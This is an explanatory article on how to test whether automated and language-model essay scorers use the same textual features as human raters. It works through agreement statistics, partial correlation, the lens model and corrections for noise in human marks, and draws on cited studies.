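# Do automated essay scorers use the same features as human raters? Evidence from correlations, partial correlations and experiments

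## How essays are scored, and why agreement does not show shared reasons

Automated essay scoring uses software to mark written work. It dates from the 1960s, when Ellis Page built Project Essay Grade, and the software now includes general language models such as GPT and Claude. Researchers usually judge a scoring system by how closely its marks match those of human raters. A close match does not show whether the software and the raters respond to the same properties of the writing.

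Suppose two raters mark five essays on a scale from 1 to 5. Rater A judges only the quality of the argument, while Rater B gives one mark per hundred words. The essay with the weakest argument happens to be 100 words long, the next weakest 200, and so on up to 500 for the strongest. Both raters therefore give identical marks, and no statistic computed from those marts could distinguish them. If they then mark a rambling 500-word essay with almost no argument and a tight 100-word essay with an excellent one, Rater A gives the first a 1 and the second a 5, while Rater B does the opposite.

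Real essays fall somewhere between these two cases. Students who have more to say tend to write more, and they often have larger vocabularies and make fewer mistakes, so the qualities a rater might care about are correlated but not identical.

### Marks, rubrics and scorers

A holistic score is one mark for the whole essay, while a trait score is a mark for a single quality, such as organization or grammar. Raters commonly work from a rubric, which lists the qualities that count and describes the levels of each. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric from an Italian master's course in psychology, where students proposed a project to promote well-being. It allows up to 10 points for coherence, 8 for originality, 6 for feasibility and 6 for pertinence, for a total of 30. An essay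 that is generally coherent, with minor logical gaps, earns 5 to 8 points for coherence, and one with several incoherent passages that impair comprehension earns 2 to 4. Two raters could both give a total of 24, one by giving 10, 4, 4 and 6 for these qualities, in that order, and the other by giving 6, 8, 6 and 4.

Any rubric is based on a construct, the ability or quality that the test's designers want to measure. The four criteria in the Italian rubric are an attempt to specify one.

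Scoring software comes in two kinds. A trained scorer has parameters fitted to human marks on sample essays. A prompted scorer is a general language model that is asked for a mark without being fitted to human marks for the task. The boundary blurs when the prompt includes marked examples. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, left such examples out of their prompts, reasoning that they turn a general model into a locally supervised one. The distinction matters to the question of shared reasons because fitting a trained scorer means searching for whatever predicts the human marks in the sample, and word count may do so even if no rater cared about length. A prompted scorer has not been fitted this way, so any reliance on length must come from its general training or from the prompt.

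### Quadratic weighted kappa

Many studies report agreement as quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and penalizes large gaps most. The definition that Corsi and colleagues use comes down to comparing two average squared gaps, the one observed and the one that chance would produce:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

$$D_{\text{observed}} = \sum_{i,j} O_{ij}\,(i-j)^2 \qquad D_{\text{chance}} = \sum_{i,j} E_{ij}\,(i-j)^2$$

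Here i and j are positions on the scale of marks. O is the share of essays that got mark i from one rater and mark j from the other. E is the share expected if each rater gave the same mix of marks but assigned them independently of the other rater. Because the formula squares each gap, one disagreement of three points counts as much as nine disagreements of one point. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

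If a human rater marks five essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a machine marks them 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, the squared gaps between their marks are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.4. Pairing every human mark with every machine mark gives 25 combinations, whose squared gaps average 2.8. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is one minus the ratio of these averages, 1 − 0.4/2.8, or 0.86. The ordinary correlation is higher, at 0.95, because it is not reduced by the machine's narrower range. To separate the effect of such differences from other disagreement, Corsi and colleagues divide QWK by the highest value that the two distributions of marks permit. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on assignments from the University of Cambridge, this raised the figure from 0.61 to 0.74.

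For raters A and B, QWK is 1 on the first five essays and 0.11 on all seven. Neither rater changed method in between.

### Features that software can count

A linguistic feature is a property of a text that software can count or compute. A scorer's feature profile is the list of correlations between that scorer's scores and each feature in a set. Comparing the profiles of humans and machines is the most common way to study whether they mark alike. Corsi and colleagues used 33 features, which fall into the six families below.

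| Family | Examples | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Word count | Whether the extra words add anything |
| Vocabulary | Type–token ratio, share of rare words | Whether the writer uses the words correctly |
| Sentence structure | Mean sentence length, depth of the grammatical tree, share of subordinate clauses | Whether the complexity helps the reader |
| Readability | Flesch reading ease, Gunning fog, Dale–Chall | Whether the text makes sense |
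| Cohesion | Number of connectives, word overlap between neighbouring sentences | Whether a "therefore" follows from anything |
| Errors | Counts of spelling, grammar and punctuation errors | How much each error matters |

The type–token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat and the cat ran" has nine words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.67. The ratio tends to fall as a text grows, because common words recur, so researchers have devised corrections for length. One of these, the Guiraud index, divides the number of different words by the square root of the total. The choice of measure can change which of two essays is rated as having the more varied vocabulary. An essay of 200 words, 120 of them different, has a ratio of 0.60 and a Guiraud index of 8.5, while an essay of 800 words, 300 of them different, has a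 lower ratio (0.38) but a higher index (10.6).

Flesch reading ease is 206.835, minus 1.015 times the mean number of words per sentence, minus 84.6 times the mean number of syllables per word. Higher values mean easier text. An essay that averages 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 59.6. If the writer cuts the sentences to an average of 12 words and keeps the same vocabulary, the score rises to 67.8. Putting an essay's sentences in random order would ruin the argument but would not change its Flesch score, type–token ratio or word count.

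Error counts need particular caution. A checker that looks words up in a dictionary will miss "there" written for "their", and may flag a correctly spelled technical term. Corsi and colleagues took all three of their error counts, including grammar, from symspellpy, a spelling-correction library, so their grammar count may be closer to a measure of spelling. Raw counts also rise with essay length, since a longer essay has more opportunities for error.

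### How far human raters agree

Human raters also disagree with each other, so a difference between a machine's score and a person's means little unless we know how much two people's scores differ. In their 2005 review of the literature on marking reliability, Meadows and Billington describe a 1912 experiment in which 142 English teachers marked copies of the same paper out of 100 and gave marks ranging from 50 to 98.

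The table gives published correlations between markers, most of them from Meadows and Billington. The biology figure comes from the *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), and the figure for college freshmen comes from Diederich, French and Carlton's *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961). O levels and A levels are British school examinations, taken at about 16 and 18.

| Material | Correlation between markers |
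|---|---|
| History honours scripts, 1936 | −0.41 to 0.85, average 0.44 |
| Papers by college freshmen, 1961 | Median 0.31 |
| O level biology essay answers, 1964 | Average 0.64 |
| English A level papers, 1976 | 0.73 to 0.85 |
| University examination answers, 1990 study | 0.47 to 0.72 in one year, 0.13 to 0.37 in the other |
| Psychology degree, compulsory units, 1997 study | 0.47 to 0.93 |

Essays are harder to mark consistently than mathematics papers. For mathematics papers from 1977, Meadows and Billington report correlations of 0.98 to 1.00 between the original mark and a re-mark.

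The study's design partly explains the low figure for freshmen. Diederich and colleagues gave 300 papers to 53 readers, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, and deliberately set no common standard. Every paper received at least five of the nine possible grades. Some of this disagreement was systematic. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together, found five "schools of thought" that gave different weight to ideas, form, style, mechanics or wording. There may therefore be no single human weighting of features for a machine to match, and a machine that departs from the average rater might still grade like one of these schools.

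The baseline also depends on how many raters' marks are averaged. When the four biology teachers' marks were compared in averaged pairs, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.84, because averaging cancels some of each teacher's random error. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in testing, treats a mark as a true score plus random error. The true score is the average an essay would get over many independent markings. If two raters correlate at 0.64, and their errors are independent and equally large, a scorer that predicted the true score perfectly would correlate with either of them at the square root of 0.64, which is 0.80. A machine can therefore agree with a rater more closely than a second rater does, simply because its scores contain less random error. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives similar ceilings for QWK from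 two raters' marks.

Many recent studies don't measure agreement between their own human raters. Gaggioli and colleagues had two raters for their Italian essays but no record of who marked which, so they could not compute the raters' agreement. Corsi and colleagues had only one moderated mark per assignment, so they took a human range of 0.47 to 0.93 from earlier work. They place the models' rank correlations of 0.34 to 0.46 at Manchester Metropolitan University and Nottingham towards or below the bottom of that range, but the range omits the worse of the two years in Donald Laming's 1990 study. Including that year puts the models' correlations inside the human range. This is weak evidence that the models mark well, because Laming concluded that the marking in that year was too imprecise to support the degree classes that candidates received.

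### Where language models stand

In 65 studies dated from January 2022 to August 2025, agreement between language models and human raters was mostly between 0.30 and 0.80, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) or correlation. Correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Within a single study, QWK could vary from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and dataset. Agreement tended to be higher on standard public essay collections than on ordinary classroom work. Many results fell below 0.70, a common target for operational scoring.

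Newer models' agreement with human raters is still in this range. In March 2026 Corsi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. On the 608 assignments held back for testing, QWK ran from 0.28 to 0.62, depending on the university and on the model or combination of models. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) also found fairly weak agreement for GPT and Llama models without task-specific training, and the models gave short or underdeveloped essays higher marks than the human raters did. *Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems* (2026) reports that no single system came closest to the human scores on every trait of argumentative essays.

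Gaggioli and colleagues found the weakest agreement, with low and non-significant QWK for all five models they tried. But they had only 67 essays, and the human raters' total scores clustered near the top of the scale, with a mean of 26.3 out of 30 and a standard deviation of 2.2, so there was little variation for any scorer to reproduce.

Even if agreement fell within a much narrower range than 0.30 to 0.80, it would not show whether scorers and raters had the same reasons for their scores. A scorer could reach a QWK of 0.5 by weighing the same qualities as the raters but doing so erratically, or by counting words with perfect consistency. The apparent level of agreement also depends on the index used. Meadows and Billington cite a case in which two judges gave the same rating 96% of the time but correlated at only 0.39, which can happen when nearly all the ratings fall in one category.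 Two judges can also correlate highly while meaning different things by a 4, as long as each is consistent.

Les Perelman made a related objection to a much-publicized 2012 study by Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner, who claimed that automated scoring was as accurate as human readers. In his *Critique of Mark D. Shermis & Ben Hamner*, Perelman argued that the study never stated what construct of writing it was measuring, and that half of its samples were one-paragraph responses rather than essays. Without a stated construct, agreement between the two sets of marks does not show what either set measures.

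### Three claims about a mark and a feature

When people say that a scorer "uses" essay length, they may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The correlational claim is that, in some set of essays, the longer ones get higher marks. Checking it takes only the marks and a program that counts words. It is true of Rater A's marks on the first five essays, even though Rater A never looks at length. A partial correlation that holds another scorer's marks constant refines the claim, but the claim is still correlational.

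The causal claim is that changing an essay's length changes its mark. To test it, a researcher has to alter essays and have them marked again, keeping everything else as fixed as possible. The causal claim can be true even when the correlational claim is false. If every student writes exactly 500 words, length cannot correlate with marks, but adding 200 words might still raise every mark. Edits rarely change only length, however. Added sentences bring new vocabulary and perhaps new arguments, and these could be the reason for a higher mark.

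The internal claim is that the model represents essay length somewhere in its computation and uses that representation to produce the score. Both parts need evidence, because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its output. A researcher can look for length information in the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, and then alter them to see whether the score changes. Nobody can do this to a human rater with comparable precision, so a comparison between people and machines has to rest on the correlational and causal claims, even when the machine's workings can be inspected.

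## What correlation, partial correlation and regression measure

Researchers usually test the correlational claim, that longer essays get higher marks, with Pearson's correlation coefficient:

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here x and y are two measurements of essay i, and the bars denote averages. The result lies between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, a human marked five essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a machine marked them 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The human marks differ from their average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the machine marks differ from theirs by −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The products of these differences add up to 6, and their squares add up to 10 for the human and 4 for the machine, so the correlation is 6/√40, or 0.95. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one variable that a straight-line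 prediction from the other explains, so if length and marks have a correlation of 0.60, length explains 36% of the variance in marks.

Spearman's correlation is the Pearson formula applied to ranks. If five essays of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,500 words get marks of 1 to 5 in that order, Spearman's correlation is 1, because each longer essay gets a higher mark. Pearson's is 0.83, because the points do not lie on a straight line. Both are zero if marks rise with length up to a point and then fall back symmetrically, as with marks of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 for essays of 100 to 500 words. So both correlations can be zero even when essays vary in length and the scorer responds strongly to it.

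### Partial correlation

Suppose a machine and a human mark the same large set of essays. The machine's marks correlate with essay length at 0.60, the human's at 0.50, and the two sets of marks correlate with each other at 0.70. Suppose also that both sets of marks have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the essays average 400 words with a standard deviation of 100.

Some correlation between machine marks and length is expected, because machine marks agree with human marks, which also rise with length. To test whether machine marks are related to length beyond this, a researcher can fit one straight line that predicts length from the human mark and another that predicts the machine mark from the human mark. For an essay with a human mark of 4, the lines predict 450 words and a machine mark of 3.7. If the essay has 550 words and a machine mark of 4, its residuals (the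 actual values minus the predicted ones) are 100 words and 0.3 points. The partial correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of residuals across all the essays.

There is no need to compute the residuals one by one, because the three plain correlations are enough. With M for the machine mark, H for the human mark and L for length:

$$r_{ML\cdot H} = \frac{r_{ML} - r_{MH}\,r_{HL}}{\sqrt{1-r_{MH}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{HL}^2}} = \frac{0.60 - 0.70 \times 0.50}{\sqrt{0.51}\,\sqrt{0.75}} = \frac{0.25}{0.62} = 0.40$$

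If the human mark accounted for all of the correlation between machine marks and length, that correlation would be 0.70 × 0.50, or 0.35. The observed correlation is 0.25 higher. The denominator rescales this difference because residuals vary less than the original marks and lengths.

Swapping the letters gives two more partial correlations from the same data.

| Statistic | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
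| Machine with length | 0.60 | Do longer essays get higher machine marks? |
| Human with length | 0.50 | Do longer essays get higher human marks? |
| Machine with human | 0.70 | Do the two scorers rank essays similarly? |
| Machine with length, given the human mark | 0.40 | Among essays with the same human mark, do longer ones get higher machine marks? |
| Human with length, given the machine mark | 0.14 | Among essays with the same machine mark, do longer ones get higher human marks? |
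| Machine with human, given length | 0.58 | Among essays of the same length, do the scorers still agree? |

The phrase "among essays with the same mark" is exact when the variables follow a joint normal distribution. Otherwise, the partial correlation only summarizes the association that remains after subtracting straight-line predictions based on the mark. It is also an estimate, and with 100 essays the 95% confidence interval around 0.14 would run from about −0.06 to 0.33. The human marks might therefore have no association with length beyond what the machine marks predict.

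### Semipartial correlations and regression coefficients

A semipartial correlation removes the third variable from only one of the other two. Removing human marks from length but not from machine marks gives 0.25/√0.75, or 0.29. The square of this, about 0.08, is the extra share of the variance in machine marks that length explains. Human marks alone explain 49% of that variance, and adding length raises this to 57%. The squared partial correlation, 0.16, is the same gain divided by the 51% that human marks don't explain.

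A regression coefficient expresses the association in marks. In the example, the best linear prediction of the machine mark is

$$\hat{M} = 3 + 0.53\,(H - 3) + 0.33\,\frac{L - 400}{100}$$

Among essays with the same human mark, an essay 100 words longer gets a machine mark one third of a point higher on average. A line fitted to a plot of the machine-mark residuals against the length residuals would have the same slope.

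The partial correlation of 0.40, the semipartial correlation of 0.29 and the regression coefficient of 0.33 all have the same numerator, 0.25, and differ only in their denominators. They always have the same sign, and if one is zero, so are the others. Two studies with identical data could report 0.40 and 0.29 for the effect of length, so readers comparing studies need to know which statistic each one used.

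### Does the machine use length more than the human does?

A scorer's marks can have a positive partial correlation with length, given the other scorer's marks, even when both scorers' marks correlate equally with length. If both correlated with length at 0.50 and with each other at 0.70, each would have a partial correlation with length of 0.24. This happens because each set of marks only partly predicts the other, so holding one constant does not remove all of the other's association with length. The gap between 0.40 and 0.14 therefore does not by itself show that the machine uses length more than the human does.

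Whichever scorer has the higher plain correlation with length always has the higher partial correlation too. The partial correlations (0.40 and 0.14) therefore give no further evidence about which scorer is more closely associated with length, even though they are further apart than the plain correlations (0.60 and 0.50). The plain correlations could themselves differ because the human marks contain more random error, or because length stands in for some quality that nobody measured.

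The ranking can even reverse when the comparison is in marks. Suppose the machine's marks have a standard deviation of only half a point, while the human's still have a standard deviation of one point. The correlations don't change, but an extra 100 words now go with 0.30 more points from the machine and 0.50 more from the human. The human's marks therefore rise more steeply with length, even though the machine's follow it more closely. Real machine marks are often compressed like this. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, their standard deviations were between 0.46 and 0.83 of the human ones.

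Holding a second model's marks constant, instead of a human's, isolates what is peculiar to the first model. Suppose both models correlate with length at 0.60, with the human at 0.70 and with each other at 0.80. Holding the second model's marks constant reduces the first model's correlation with length from 0.60 to 0.25. Holding only the human's marks constant reduces it to 0.40, and holding both constant reduces it to 0.22. Adding the second model's marks therefore removes nearly half of the association that the human's marks could not account for. This is not evidence that length has no effect on the first model's marks. If two programs both awarded marks by word count with a little random error, each one's correlation with length would fall from nearly 1 to about 0.7 once the other's marks were held constant, even though length is the only feature either program uses.

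Machine marks seem to have a good deal in common that human marks do not capture. Corsi and colleagues found that the errors of their three language models correlated at 0.74 to 0.78 after partialling out the human mark. An error is the machine mark minus the human mark, and subtracting the human mark makes no difference once it is held constant, so these figures are also the partial correlations between the models' marks. They do not show what the models share, which could be a preference for certain linguistic features or sensitivity to a real quality of the assignments that the human markers judged less reliably.

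### The lens model

Partial correlation can also separate the agreement between two scorers into a part that measured features account for and a part that they don't. This method comes from the lens model, which psychologists devised to study how people judge things they cannot observe directly. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik, who worked on perception in the 1920s and 1930s. For example, a person has to infer an object's distance from imperfect cues, such as the size of its image on the retina. These cues are the "lens" between the object and the judgment.

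Kenneth Hammond extended the model from perception to expert judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four cues in the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond correlated the cues with the patients' measured IQs and with each psychologist's estimates. Comparing the two sets of correlations shows whether a judge relies on the cues that are informative about IQ. The median correlation between estimated and measured IQ was 0.47.

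In 1964 Ledyard Tucker published the form of the lens model equation that is now standard. Researchers first used it to compare a judge with the truth, but it works equally well for two judges, as Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, explain. For a human and a machine marking the same essays, it reads:

$$r = G\,R_h R_m + C\,\sqrt{1-R_h^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_m^2}$$

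A researcher can fit one regression that predicts the human marks from a set of linguistic features, and another that predicts the machine marks from the same features. Each mark is then the sum of its regression's prediction and a residual.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value when length is the only feature |
|---|---|---|
| r | Correlation between human and machine marks | 0.70 |
| R_h | Correlation between the human marks and their predictions | 0.50 |
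| R_m | Correlation between the machine marks and their predictions | 0.60 |
| G | Correlation between the two sets of predictions | 1 |
| C | Correlation between the two sets of residuals | 0.58 |

The equation holds because the residuals from a least-squares regression do not correlate with the features in the sample used to fit it. The human residuals therefore do not correlate with the machine predictions, nor the machine residuals with the human predictions. This means the correlation between the two scorers comes only from the correlation between their predictions and the correlation between their residuals. The square roots appear because the spread of the residuals shrinks as the features predict the marks better. The split is exact only if both regressions are linear and use the same features and the same essays.

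With length as the only feature, both sets of predictions rise in a straight line with length, so they correlate perfectly and G is 1. Putting in the other numbers gives

$$0.70 = 1 \times 0.50 \times 0.60 \;+\; 0.58 \times \sqrt{0.75} \times \sqrt{0.64} = 0.30 + 0.40$$

C equals the partial correlation between machine and human marks given length, because both are defined as the correlation between the two sets of marks after subtracting what length predicts from each. With more features, C is the partial correlation given all of them. The 0.30 is agreement that length can account for statistically. It could arise even if neither scorer used length, as long as both rewarded something that longer essays tend to have.

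Adding a feature usually changes the split. Suppose the researcher also counts errors per hundred words, and this error rate is uncorrelated with length. It correlates at −0.40 with the human marks and −0.10 with the machine marks. The part the features account for rises from 0.30 to 0.34, and the rest falls to 0.36. G drops to 0.87 because errors matter more, relative to length, in predicting the human marks than in predicting the machine marks.

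Psychologists often leave out the term containing C, and Doherty and colleagues do so on the grounds that it is usually small. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers and found an average C of only 0.05. But in many of these tasks the researchers supplied the cues, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed that C was zero where a paper gave no value. C averaged 0.13 in tasks where the judges had to work out the cues for themselves, compared with 0.03 where the researchers supplied them. Essay raters also have to work out the cues for themselves, because they read the whole text rather than a list of 33 numbers. Dropping the term containing C from the worked example would remove more than half of the agreement.

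A large C means that the two scorers agree about something outside the linear predictions. They might both respond to the quality of the argument, or to a feature that the researcher left out. They might also both respond to length nonlinearly, such as by giving no further credit beyond 500 words. Researchers cannot tell from the equation which of these explains the agreement.

R_h and R_m are also ambiguous. In research on judgment, a low value is usually taken to mean that the judge does not apply the same policy from one case to the next. For essays, it could equally mean that the rater consistently rewards qualities that no feature measures. Averaging the ratings of several judges tends to raise the value. Doherty and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which 16 insurance managers rated job applicants. The correlation between a manager's ratings and the predictions ranged from 0.45 to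 0.70, and for the managers' average rating it was 0.74. If a researcher compares one human rater with the average of several models, the features will therefore probably predict the models' average mark better, even if every scorer weighs the features alike.

### Comparing weights instead of marks

Some studies use the lens model to compare the weights that two judges give to the cues. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) compares ten language models with the European Court of Human Rights on 1,000 of the court's decisions about the right to a fair trial. It describes each case by 45 yes-or-no features and fits one regression to the court's decisions and one to each language model's. It then computes the cosine similarity between the court's coefficients and each language model's, which is 1 when the weights are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity ranged from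 −0.21 to 0.84 across the language models.

In a set of credit decisions, Weller and Barkett found that GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% of applicants as good risks and DeepSeek-v3.2 only 5.5%, yet their accuracy was 48% and 53%. Half of the applicants were good risks, so both models did about as well as guessing. The example shows that models with similar accuracy can follow different policies, but it doesn't show that two accurate judges would differ as much.

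When features are correlated, two scorers can have a low cosine similarity but a high G. For example, one scorer might use only the word count and another only the number of different words, in a set of essays where these features correlate at 0.90. The scorers share no features, so their cosine similarity is 0, but their predictions correlate at 0.90, so G is 0.90. G measures how similarly the scorers rank these particular essays, so it can be high even when they use different features.

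Wang and Engelhard (2017), in *Using a Multifocal Lens Model and Rasch Measurement Theory*, also used the lens model to compare groups of human raters: three experts and 20 trained raters, who scored 100 essays by seventh-grade students. Instead of regression, they used a Rasch model, which estimates each student's proficiency while allowing for the severity of the raters and the difficulty of each trait. The two groups' estimates correlated at 0.94, but only 35% of students got estimates within half a unit of each other. Half a unit is a strict tolerance when the estimates have a standard deviation of about three units, so the 35% is consistent with the high correlation. The experts also treated organization and development of ideas as much harder than language and conventions, while the trained raters saw a smaller difference.

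Doherty and colleagues note that hundreds of studies have found these regressions useful as models of judgment, even where they do not mirror the judge's mental operations. For language models, Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, divides the judge's side of the lens into two steps. The model first encodes the cues in its internal states, then turns those states into an answer. Researchers can examine each step separately, whereas a regression of marks on features treats the two as one.

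### Many overlapping features

Regression coefficients become unstable when features are as strongly correlated as word count and the number of different words. Suppose the machine marks correlate at 0.60 with word count and at 0.58 with the number of different words, and the two features again correlate at 0.90. The standardized coefficients, which measure every variable in standard deviations, are 0.41 for word count and 0.21 for different words. If another sample gave correlations of 0.58 and 0.60 instead, the coefficients would swap, and the number of different words would appear to matter about twice as much as word count. The predictions would barely change, because the two features contain mostly the same information.

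Principal component analysis replaces the overlapping features with a smaller set of uncorrelated ones. It first puts every feature on the same scale. The first component is the weighted sum of features that varies most from essay to essay, and each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. For the two features in the example, the first component is essentially their average, which accounts for 95% of their combined variance, and the second is the difference between them. Machine marks correlate at 0.61 with the average and 0.04 with the difference. The analysis therefore shows a clear association with what the two features share, but not how much of that association belongs to each feature.

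Corsi and colleagues reduced their 33 features to six components, which kept 79.8% of the features' variance. The method does not use the marks to form the components, so the discarded 20% could include something that matters to a rater. Researchers then name each component based on the features with the largest weights. A component named "sentence complexity and readability" combines many measurements, so a correlation with it does not show which of them a scorer responds to.

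Other methods keep the original features and try to divide the explained variance fairly among them. *Comparing Predictors in Multivariate Regression Models* (Azen and Budescu, 2006) describes dominance analysis, which compares how much each feature adds to R², the share of variance explained, across all possible subsets of the other features. In the example, word count explains 36.0% of the variance in machine marks on its own and adds 3.2 percentage points if the number of different words is already in the regression, an average of 19.6. The number of different words explains 33.6% on its own and adds 0.8 points after word count, an average of 17.2. The two averages add up to 36.8%, the share the two features explain together.

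With more features, which of two adds more can depend on which others are already in the regression. Azen (2000), in *Inference for Predictor Comparisons*, distinguishes complete dominance, in which one feature adds more than another to every subset of the other features, from weaker forms that compare averages. The number of subsets doubles with each new feature, so six components require 63 regressions, but 33 features would require about 8.6 billion.

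SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the same kind of averaging to explain a single prediction. Researchers often apply it to a proxy model, a simple, readable model fitted to reproduce the marks of a scorer that cannot be read directly. Suppose the proxy gives a 4 to every essay with more than 400 words and fewer than five errors, and a 2 to all the others. If half of the essays are long enough, 80% have few enough errors, and the two properties are independent, the average prediction is 2.8. For an essay that meets both conditions, the SHAP values must account for the 1.2 points between its prediction and the average.

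If length is known first, the expected mark rises from 2.8 to 3.6, and learning the number of errors then adds the remaining 0.4. If the number of errors is known first, the expected mark rises by only 0.2, and length then adds 1.0. SHAP averages over the two orders and credits length with 0.9 points and the low number of errors with 0.3. To rank features over a whole set of essays, researchers usually average the absolute values of these credits.

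The calculation is harder to interpret when features overlap, because the researcher has to choose how to fill in the features that are not yet known. Filling them in from essays of all kinds can produce an impossible essay, such as one that is 100 words long but contains 200 different words. Filling them in only from similar essays avoids this, but it can give credit to a feature that the proxy never uses, because that feature helps to predict one that it does use. Either way, the credits describe the proxy, so if the proxy reproduces only 37% of the variance in the original scorer's marks, SHAP does not explain the other 63%.

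## How these statistics can mislead

In the running example, holding the human marks constant reduced the correlation between machine marks and essay length from 0.60 to 0.40. That calculation assumes that the human marks contain no error, but real marks do, and this error alone can make a machine seem to use length more than people do.

### Noise in the mark held constant

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with 120 simulated summer days. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise with temperature and have no other connection, yet they correlate at 0.49. Holding the recorded temperature constant reduces the correlation to −0.02. Holding constant people's ratings of how hot the day felt reduces it only to 0.33, because the ratings have a reliability of just 0.40. Days with the same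 rating still differ in temperature, and the hotter ones have more ice cream sales and more deaths. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the analysis found a spurious partial correlation 92% of the time.

A human mark is an imprecise measure of an essay's quality. Among essays that all got a 4, some deserved more and some less. The better ones tend to be longer, and an accurate machine will give them higher marks, so length will predict the machine's mark among them even if the machine doesn't reward length itself.

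If the reliability of the human marks is known, a researcher can correct for this by dividing every correlation that involves them by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.70, the partial correlation between machine marks and length falls from 0.40 to 0.23:

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.35/0.70}{\sqrt{1-0.49/0.70}\,\sqrt{1-0.25/0.70}} = \frac{0.10}{0.44} = 0.23$$

Correcting for noise in the human marks also raises their plain correlation with length from 0.50 to 0.60, the same as the machine's, and their partial correlation given the machine marks from 0.14 to 0.22. If the machine marks contain no random error, noise in the human marks explains the whole difference between the two scorers' correlations with length.

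Real differences between correlations can be so small that a little noise could explain them. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) measured how strongly features of French essays correlated with each rater's scores and with the reference proficiency levels. On average, the correlations were 0.01 lower for human raters than for the reference levels, and 0.01 higher for the models.

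The result of the correction depends heavily on the reliability.

| Assumed reliability of the human marks | Machine with length, given the human mark |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | −0.15 |

Lord (1972), in *Significance Test for a Partial Correlation Corrected for Attenuation*, warned that one cannot safely infer even the sign of the true partial correlation from noisy scores, and that the corrected value can have an overwhelming sampling error. The lower rows of the table are plausible. Uto's results imply that a single rater's reliability is about 0.76 on ASAP, a public collection of school essays, but only about 0.50 on ELLIPSE, which contains essays by English learners. Averaging two raters' marks raises these figures to 0.86 and 0.67.

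Larger samples worsen the problem because they make it easier to detect the association that the noisy control did not remove. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate how often a study would wrongly report a unique contribution when both predictors have a reliability of 0.80. The rate is 9% with 300 observations, 16% with 3,000 and 25% with 30,000, even though they assumed weaker correlations for the larger studies.

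They recommend structural equation models, which estimate the error in each measurement. These models need several measurements of each quality, such as marks from more than one rater. With only one, a researcher can repeat the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities, as in the table above. Both approaches need more data than an analysis that ignores measurement error. In their simulation with strong confounding, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.1 four times out of five took about 800 observations when the control variable was measured perfectly, 1,600 when its reliability was 0.80, and tens of thousands when it was 0.40.

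A similar correction exists for overall agreement. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which compares machine marks with estimated true scores. PRMSE is one minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the two to the variance of the true scores. In the running example, with a reliability of 0.70, PRMSE is 0.57, while the same calculation with the raw human marks gives 0.40.

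### Apparent shared error

Noise in human marks can also make two machines seem to share mistakes. Suppose each machine's marks correlate with true quality at 0.95 and their remaining errors are independent. The two sets of marks then correlate at 0.90, purely because both follow quality. If the human mark has a reliability of 0.60, each machine correlates with it at 0.73, the square root of 0.54. The partial correlation between the machines, given the human mark, is

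$$\frac{0.90-0.54}{1-0.54} = 0.78$$

These machines' marks remain correlated because they reflect the part of true quality that the human mark missed, not because they share errors. Controlling for the average of two such raters' marks would still leave a partial correlation of 0.69, and even controlling for a human mark with a reliability of 0.90 would leave 0.47. Corsi and colleagues found partial correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 between language models, no higher than the 0.78 for these imaginary machines, although their models agreed less closely with the human marks.

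Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran into the same problem with real essays. They compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On the ELLIPSE essays, the four judges agreed with one another at an average QWK of 0.38, but with the human labels at only 0.18. They point out that noisy labels or a common offset could produce this pattern. The judges did share an offset, since 36% of the human ratings were in the top two levels, compared with no more than about 4% of any judge's ratings. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because individual human raters agreed with their colleagues at 0.50.

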